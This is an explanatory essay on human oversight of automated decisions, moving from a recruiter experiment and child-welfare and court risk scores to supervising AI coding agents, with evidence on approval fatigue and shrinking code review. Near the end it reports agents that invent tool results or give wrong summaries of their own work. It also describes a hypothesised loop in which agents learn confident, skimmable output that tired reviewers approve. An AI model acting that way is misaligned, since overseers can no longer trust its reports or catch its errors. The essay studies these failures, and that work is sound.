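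In his model, a candidate is either good (q = 1) or not (q = 0), and the chance of a good one is p. The tool gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The density of scores is as^(a−1) for good candidates and a(1 − s)^(a−1) for the others, where a is the tool's precision. If a is 1, the scores are random. As a increases, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and the others' towards 0. By Bayes' rule, a recruiter who sees the score should believe that the candidate is good with probability

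P = ps^(a−1) / [ps^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)].

She can then follow the tool or study the application herself, at a cost C of less than a half. Dell'Acqua assumes that studying always leads to the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1, studying is worth 1 − C, while following the tool is worth P if she hires and 1 − P if she rejects. She therefore makes the effort only when

C < P < 1 − C,

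in other words when the score leaves her unsure enough.

Suppose that half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Applications she studies | Wrong decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (random) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Recruiters and caseworkers ignore a useless tool, so it does no harm, and an excellent tool does little harm because it's almost always right. In between, they leave more and more decisions to a tool that still makes mistakes. As the tool improves, accuracy therefore follows a U shape, falling at first and then rising.

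This depends heavily on the assumption that studying an application always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that the same tension would exist without it. How strong the tension would be depends on how good the recruiter is. In his experiment, recruiters without a tool made the right decision 72% of the time. If the recruiter in the example were right only that often when she studied an application, whatever its score, she would make about 79% of decisions correctly with the 75% tool and 87% with the 85% tool. She would make better decisions with the better tool, even though she would study fewer applications.

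### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each at their usual rates, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether to interview each candidate, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a maths test, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold.

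He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group worked without a tool. Two used algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, one about 85% accurate and the other about 75%. The fourth used a "perfect" tool that gave the right answer.

The recruiters' instructions described the tools truthfully. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" but made "a few mistakes for candidates that were close calls". Those with the 75% tool read that it had performed "well" but made "some mistakes". Both groups also read the percentage. The group with the perfect tool read that it was right more than 99% of the time.

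All the recruiters assessed the first four applications without help and the next eight with their tool, if they had one. After each of these 12, they learned whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which they assessed without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for the group without a tool.

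| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without a tool (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 16 seconds), while recruiters with the 85% tool took almost as long as those without one. So there is better evidence that the worse tool slowed recruiters down than that the better one made them less attentive.

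It's less clear how the recruiters used the extra time. Each application had several sections they had to click to open, and they opened about as many with either tool. They may have read the sections more carefully or spent the time working out why they disagreed with the tool.

The extra time also shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the 32 applications to 8 in the second. They may just have gotten faster with practice, since their advantage in accuracy stayed about the same. But if their vigilance declined, it declined within half an hour.

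### Whether their decisions were better

Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together "may require lower quality AI". The evidence for this is weak on the simplest measure, the share of correct decisions. That share was one percentage point higher with the worse tool (p = 0.52), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points in favour of the better tool to four in favour of the worse one.

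His other main measure scored each decision from 1 to 10, based on whether it was correct and how confident the recruiter was. A correct decision made with extreme confidence scored 10, and a mistake made with the same confidence scored 1. Recruiters using the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. He had registered both measures in advance. One borderline result out of two is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't enough evidence to choose a worse tool.

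The figures for how often recruiters followed the tool are also puzzling. Suppose a recruiter never looked at the 75% tool and was right 72% of the time on her own. She would still agree with it in about 61% of cases if her errors were unrelated to the tool's, and more often if both tended to be wrong about the same candidates. Yet recruiters followed this tool in only 53% of cases. Given their accuracy, they would have had to correct about 95% of its errors and wrongly overrule it in about 31% of the cases it got right. People who get 28% of cases wrong by themselves seem unlikely to spot nearly every error, so Dell'Acqua may have counted "following" more strictly than ordinary agreement.

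He attributes most of the worse tool's benefit to experienced recruiters, who were more willing to disagree with it. Recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained 3.1 percentage points from the 75% tool, and the others gained 0.4. With the perfect tool, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8, because experienced recruiters overruled it more often. These patterns are plausible, since overruling a tool helps only if it's wrong. But neither difference between the two groups would be statistically significant on its own.

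Dell'Acqua devotes the least discussion to comparing the recruiters' results with those of the tools working alone. In 1,000 applications, the 85% tool would make 150 errors alone, but there were about 256 when a recruiter made the final decision. The 75% tool would make 250 errors alone and about 246 with a recruiter. A firm that cared only about accuracy would have done best to let the 85% tool decide alone.

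In the title of *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins asks whether it's better when the human is asleep at the wheel. These recruiters would have done better by following the tool every time. Even those with the perfect tool, who had read that it was almost never wrong and had eight chances to see this for themselves, went against it about 15% of the time.

Recruiters in a real firm might add more than those in Dell'Acqua's study. His recruiters had to ignore everything except mathematical ability, and both they and the algorithms worked from data from the same survey. A recruiter who could phone a former employer would sometimes learn things that weren't in the tool's data.

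The experiment has been influential, and the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, has included it in a retrospective on its foundational research. But it still seems to be a working paper, and no direct replication appears to have been published. The closest independent evidence is probably the 2020 experiment with airport screeners, whose distrust of the software led them to dismiss many correct alarms.

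### Risk scores in child welfare and the courts

The 2019 researchers gave the risk score as their main example of an imperfect tool worth having as a supplement. A fault in a child-welfare system later showed what experienced staff do when such a score is wrong.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation. A computer gives them a risk score to help. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so some scores were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the scores the system should have shown.

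Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that the staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones. When the displayed score was too low, staff often screened the report in anyway, avoiding errors of omission.

The screeners could do this because they didn't depend on the score for information. They could look up the family's correct history in the county's records and knew how to interpret it. They had also received extensive training and had made these decisions before the tool existed. Bainbridge's worry about automated plants applies here too, because the county's next generation of screeners may learn the job with a score already on the screen.

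De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that a larger share of screened-in reports led to services for the family after the tool came into use. Gupta takes this as a sign that staff and the tool together did better than either would alone. The finding is encouraging, but other things may have changed at the same time. The share would also rise if staff became more cautious about screening reports in, and it doesn't account for children whose reports staff wrongly screened out.

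The study shows that people can cope with a tool's errors. Staff made good decisions despite the faulty scores, but nothing suggests that they would have done worse with correct ones.

Green (2022) is much more pessimistic. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

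In online experiments that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, members of the public estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but did worse than the score alone. They were also bad at judging their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score led to higher estimates of risk for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

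These participants were in much the same position as Dell'Acqua's recruiters. They worked from a short written profile, had little information that the algorithm lacked, and performed worse than it did. As a result, their changes made its answers worse on average. They also had no legal training, so judges might behave differently.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues evaluated a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk assessments for randomly chosen defendants in real cases. In their 2023 analysis, the assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some of the same researchers later analysed the trial again and found that the assessments didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

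The Dane County results contradict a simple reading of Green and Chen's experiments, in which the algorithm did better than the people. The results probably differ because of who was deciding and what they knew. A judge has legal experience and hears from the lawyers on both sides, while the assessment uses only a few facts about the defendant's age and record. The trial also wasn't a success for supplementary use, since the extra evidence made so little difference. It's hard to say whether the judge considered the assessments and found nothing new in them, or mostly ignored them.

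Accuracy is particularly difficult to measure in court. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem because he knew every candidate's test score, but the task in his study was more artificial.

### Weakening a tool on purpose

None of these studies tested an organisation that deliberately made its own tool worse. The 75% tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment combined two mediocre algorithms, and Allegheny County's errors were accidental. An organisation that wanted to weaken a tool would have to show that the person's extra attention removed more errors than the weakening added.

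In 1,000 applications, a tool that is 75% accurate makes 100 more errors than one that is 85% accurate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made up for these and perhaps prevented about ten more, although the confidence interval also includes their making about 20 more errors than with the better tool. They also took more than three hours longer. If the extra time was what helped, a firm could keep the better tool and pay its recruiters to spend longer on each application.

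Whether a person can make up for a tool's errors depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases and the tool in a share r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right, and the chance that it's the person is

h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + r(1 − h)].

Suppose a recruiter makes the right yes-or-no decision 72% of the time and a tool does so 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the recruiter is right in 31% of the cases where they disagree. With a tool that is 75% accurate, she is right in 46% of them, so always trusting herself over the tool would still make her slightly less accurate than following it. She is right in more than half of the disagreements only if she is more accurate than the tool.

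A person who is worse than the tool on average can still help if she knows when to overrule it. If an Allegheny screener sees an earlier investigation in the records that the score doesn't seem to reflect, she has a specific reason to disagree. Dell'Acqua's recruiters seldom had such a reason. Independent information is therefore more important than general alertness, and weakening the tool doesn't give people that information.

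The strongest case for weakening a tool is in a job where the person must make every decision, knows important things the tool doesn't, and would otherwise stop using that knowledge. Even then, the organisation would be choosing to make mistakes it could have avoided. Suppose a family goes without help because a screener failed to correct a score, and the county admits that it had a better model but chose a worse one to keep its staff attentive. The county might be able to show that its policy reduced errors overall, but it would need very good evidence, and none exists at present.

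Managers could also use the case for less reliable automation to excuse a bad tool. Green argues that requiring human oversight can give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms, and lets them shift the blame to junior staff. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case. Less reliable automation should have to pass the same test, since it depends entirely on people catching the errors.

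### Misleading people about a tool

An organisation could instead keep the good tool and tell people that it's worse than it is. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underestimates the tool's precision will study some applications that she would otherwise have left to the tool, and she'll always get those right. The organisation gets the extra effort without adding any errors.

Dell'Acqua presents this as a remark about people who underrate algorithms, not as a recommendation, and notes that the model excludes cases in which the tool is more accurate than the person. The deception would do the most harm in those cases. Recruiters already did worse than the 85% tool when they knew its accuracy, and they would probably overrule more of its correct answers if they thought it was right only 75% of the time.

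The deception would also be hard to maintain, because anyone who gets feedback can work out roughly how often a tool is right. Staff who discover that their employer lied about one tool may not believe what it tells them about the next. It's also unfair to hold people responsible for decisions while misinforming them about the evidence. Secretly weakening a tool is worse, because people who remember how good it used to be may keep trusting it.

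### Judging first and seeing the advice afterwards

A better way to keep people thinking is to have them decide before they see the tool's answer, as radiologists did with the safety net in the German breast-screening study. A recruiter could decide whether to interview a candidate, then see the tool's recommendation and reconsider if it differed from their decision.

Suppose she judges 72% of 1,000 candidates correctly, the tool judges 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 654 candidates and be wrong on only 42 of those. On the other 346, the tool will be right 238 times and she will be right 108 times. Her second look at those 346 therefore has to get more than 238 right, or about 69%, to make fewer errors overall than the tool alone. That's demanding, but she has fewer cases to think about, and the disagreement gives her a definite reason to think about each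 one.

This estimate is optimistic, because the recruiter and the tool will probably make some of the same mistakes on close calls. Recruiters may also defend their first answer instead of reconsidering it. A firm could give the second look to a colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the tool.

The firm could also let the algorithm decide the clear cases and leave the close ones to a recruiter, since Dell'Acqua's better algorithm made its mistakes on close calls. The recruiter wouldn't see the algorithm's recommendations, so she would have to judge those applications herself. But the firm would first have to check that recruiters do better than the algorithm on close calls. Dell'Acqua didn't report whether they do.

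Judging first saves no labour, because a person still has to study every case. The 2019 researchers objected that asking people to judge first comes close to telling them not to use the tool. That objection is serious in hiring, because firms buy the software mainly to get through applications faster. It matters less in a child-welfare office, where someone has to read every report anyway and missing a child in danger is far worse than spending a few more minutes on a case.

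## The steps people keep when AI agents do the work

A caseworker with a risk score still makes every decision herself, but an AI agent can leave her much less to do. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works toward a goal someone gives it, using tools that let it do things like edit files and run commands. It can change a website itself, for example, rather than explain how to do it as a chatbot might. It makes a plan, takes an action, uses the result to choose the next action, and continues until the work seems finished or it needs help.

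Suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order. Someone sets the goal of refunding what the customer paid for the returned item. A developer plans which files to change and how to calculate the refund, then writes the code and tests it on sample orders. A colleague reviews her proposed change, called a pull request, and approves it or asks for corrections. The shop then releases the feature. A coding agent can do the planning, writing and testing without stopping, and the developer may type only a sentence or two before she receives the finished change.

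Suppose a customer buys two £50 jackets with a £20 voucher, so she pays £80. If she returns one, the shop wants to refund £40, but the agent plans to refund the listed price of £50.

### Plans, approvals and reviews

The developer could keep the planning and leave the rest to the agent. A plan is short and easy to correct. If she reads the words "listed price" and remembers the vouchers, she can fix the mistake before the agent writes any code. But the agent may not follow even a good plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

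She could instead approve each action before the agent takes it. This can stop an obviously dangerous action, such as deleting the customer database, but it wouldn't help much with the refund. The agent asks to open a file, change a calculation and run some tests, and each request looks reasonable by itself. After dozens of requests, she may approve the next one without reading it, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that an approval people give as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

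Or she could review the finished work. She would then see the whole change, but it would include a lot of code she didn't write, and the tests would already pass. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden errors. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

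People who take part in an agent's work more often don't necessarily check it more. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

### An experiment on planning and execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan, supervising its actions, or both. The study assigned 248 people from a crowdsourcing platform to four groups. Each person worked with an agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight.

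One of the four groups could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the agent's plan. In a second group, the agent proposed one action at a time, and people could accept it, give feedback or choose another action themselves. A third group could do both, and the fourth just received the agent's plan and results. The plans were flawed for three of the tasks and correct for the other three.

| Tasks completed correctly | Initial plan | Agent alone | User supervises actions | User edits plan | User does both |
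|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Overall, taking part made no consistent difference, though it made the work more demanding. On some tasks, it had large effects, both good and bad. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. People who could only supervise the actions never completed this task, while those who could edit the plan sometimes completed it by splitting the step. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary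 that didn't match the request, and supervising its actions helped.

People also damaged plans that were already correct. Those who could edit the alarm plan completed the task less often than those who couldn't, and editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. Such edits are wrong overrides made at an earlier step.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they had difficulty knowing which plans needed changing. Among participants who couldn't edit, about 87% said they trusted the flawed plans to produce the right result. That trust was sometimes reasonable, since the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan.

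GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when He and colleagues published their results, and newer agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Users would then have fewer bad plans to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. The participants were also doing simulated errands for strangers, so they lacked the kind of knowledge a developer has about her own shop.

### Mistakes that later steps inherit

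The currency task shows why an agent's mistake is hard to confine to one step. The parts of the border decision were mostly independent, but each step of an agent's work usually builds on the result of the previous one. The code that refunds £50 correctly follows the plan, and if the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check for £50 too.

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent makes 50 mistakes in planning and 50 in writing code. Its tests catch 80% of the coding mistakes but only 10% of the planning mistakes, because the tests rest on the same misunderstanding as the plan. That leaves 10 coding mistakes and 45 planning mistakes for the reviewer. If she only checks that the code matches the plan, she can find the coding mistakes but not the planning mistakes.

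Tracing a mistake afterwards is also difficult. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that make up a tool's result and then base later steps on it. When several agents work together, one may leave out information another needs. The record can be very long, and an agent's own summary of what it did may be wrong. Someone investigating the refund could reasonably blame the plan, the tests or the reviewer.

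Giving the developer a step that doesn't depend on the agent's plan would help. Before the agent starts, she could write down a few sample orders, including one with a voucher, and the refund each should produce. This takes a few minutes and serves the same purpose as having a recruiter judge a candidate before seeing the tool's answer. Her tests catch only the problems she thinks of, but the agent can't pass them by repeating its own mistake.

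### When only review is left

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show what can happen to code review when agents write most of the code. (Hao He led this study, and Gaole He led the planning experiment.) They followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

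The company reached that point in about ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the share the company labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

The table converts the percentages that He and colleagues report into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests and ending with 310.

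| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

In total, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on around three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without a comment. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since good code may not need one.

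Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written code more casually than other code; the problem was mostly the volume of code to review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

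The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly. There could still be slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, or errors that customers have no reason to report, like the £10 overpayment. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. Like ACC when it lowered its threshold for accepting claims, the company handed over more work partly because its staff couldn't keep up, which isn't evidence that the automated reviewer was good enough to work unsupervised.

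Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 collections of AI research code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The rate was already low before coding agents were in use, so low review in this group isn't entirely due to AI.

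*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of this code without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members.

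Reviewers now share the review with AI as well. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This saves time, but if an AI explanation such as "refunds the item price" reflects a misunderstanding of the new code, the reviewer may adopt it. However, 89% of respondents said they checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid.

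Reviewing an AI's work can also be unsatisfying. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In the 2026 study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, eight university tutors spent a semester reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they remained unsure about their impact. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

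### Whether people and AI do better together

A shop might accept dull review work if it led to better code than the person or the agent could produce alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments to see how often this happens. They measured the difference with a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation.

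A value of 0 means that adding the weaker partner made no difference. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but on average an organisation would have got better results by leaving the task to the stronger of the two. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, since they did worse than the 85% accurate tool they were using.

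These results provide little evidence about complementary allocation because very few of the experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Assigning subtasks this way would have prevented wrong overrides.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second result comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

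Experiments with some division of labour, such as separate subtasks, had better results on both comparisons (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). This is encouraging for the 2019 proposal but far from a test of it, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. A better result could also just be a smaller loss. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments. These could give the same people and the same AI a task with the parts assigned in advance, and compare this with letting the person revise the AI's answer.

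In *AutoAnalysis*, agents did most of the work. The researchers set the question and the rules for including a study, and agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that early errors can affect all later stages. If an agent wrongly rejects a paper at screening, no later agent reads it, and the next search won't follow its references to other studies.

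A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the extracted numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if it missed nothing, a sample of 30 without an error could still come from a set with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

### The argument that overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer," a problem beyond having too much work for too few reviewers. They argue that someone has to supervise an agent while it runs because nobody can test it on every sequence of actions it might take. This person must pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and follow a record that grows faster than she can read it. She begins to approve actions out of habit and, like Bainbridge's operators, loses the skills she no longer uses.

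They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train new agents on them, the agents may get better at producing work that tired people approve. For example, an agent might learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would weaken supervision further, making the next round of approvals even less informative.

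This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for its steps varies. Approval fatigue fits the research on complacency well. The claim that using agents makes people worse at supervising them is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but the study didn't measure whether they could spot an error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents made no clear difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but nobody seems to have measured it yet.

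The proposed remedies fall into six groups. Some add effort at the right moment, for example by asking the developer to record her own view before she sees the agent's. Others reduce the number of decisions people make. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it, and ordinary software could check anything that doesn't need judgement. Organisations could also monitor the supervision itself by tracking how long reviews take or by running catch trials, in which known errors are planted in an agent's work.

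The other three groups concern the job of overseeing the agent. People could regularly do the task without AI and be trained on what kinds of error to expect. They could take breaks and rotate between tasks. The overseer should also have the right expertise, shouldn't benefit personally from approving the work, and shouldn't face output targets that punish careful checking. The company that set out to double its pull requests imposed that kind of target.

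Some of these remedies conflict. Requiring a reason for every approval makes reviewers think more carefully, but it also adds work for people who are already tired. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the metric. If a firm tracks review times, for instance, a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it.

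Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. This difference doesn't show that people can't adapt. The older finding that practice doesn't cure complacency is a better answer. The second objection is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them. The third is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI gets better at doing what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on users' approvals works only if users scrutinise what they approve.

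### Why today's division may not last

AI agents take over more and larger steps over time, whereas a border gate's job stays the same from year to year, though the gate may get a little better at it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people wrote nearly all the code at first, but little more than a year later they were labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Near the end of the study, the company also began to let AI approve some changes.

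Longer tasks change what each human step involves, even if its name stays the same. When an agent adds one refund feature, a developer who keeps the planning step can consider how to handle vouchers. If the agent rebuilds the shop's whole returns system, the plan may contain hundreds of such choices, and she'll probably see only a summary. Review also takes longer. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers who fixed the hidden errors took about 11 minutes for a single function, including the time to get it written and corrected. At that pace, 40 functions would take more than seven hours.

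An agent also has more chances to make a mistake in a longer task. One that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks without a mistake, but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Agents can notice and correct some of their own errors, so real results may be better. But a step that is safe to leave unwatched in a short task may not be safe to leave unwatched in a long one, because much more depends on it.

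An organisation could try to test whether an agent does each step better than a person, but the result might soon be out of date. Three new Claude models came out in the last eight months of the study of 802 developers. Testing an agent on thousands of similar cases is practical for passport photographs but much less so for software changes, which all differ. Agents are most likely to pass on narrow, repetitive steps, such as checking that code follows a standard format.

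The shop could instead decide which steps people keep based on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer might have to approve any change that affects what customers pay or deletes their data, regardless of who wrote it or how long the task took. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A rule like this wouldn't need rewriting every time a better agent came out. But if the shop also relies on the agent to identify which changes affect payments, a refund error that the agent has labelled "page layout" will never reach the developer.
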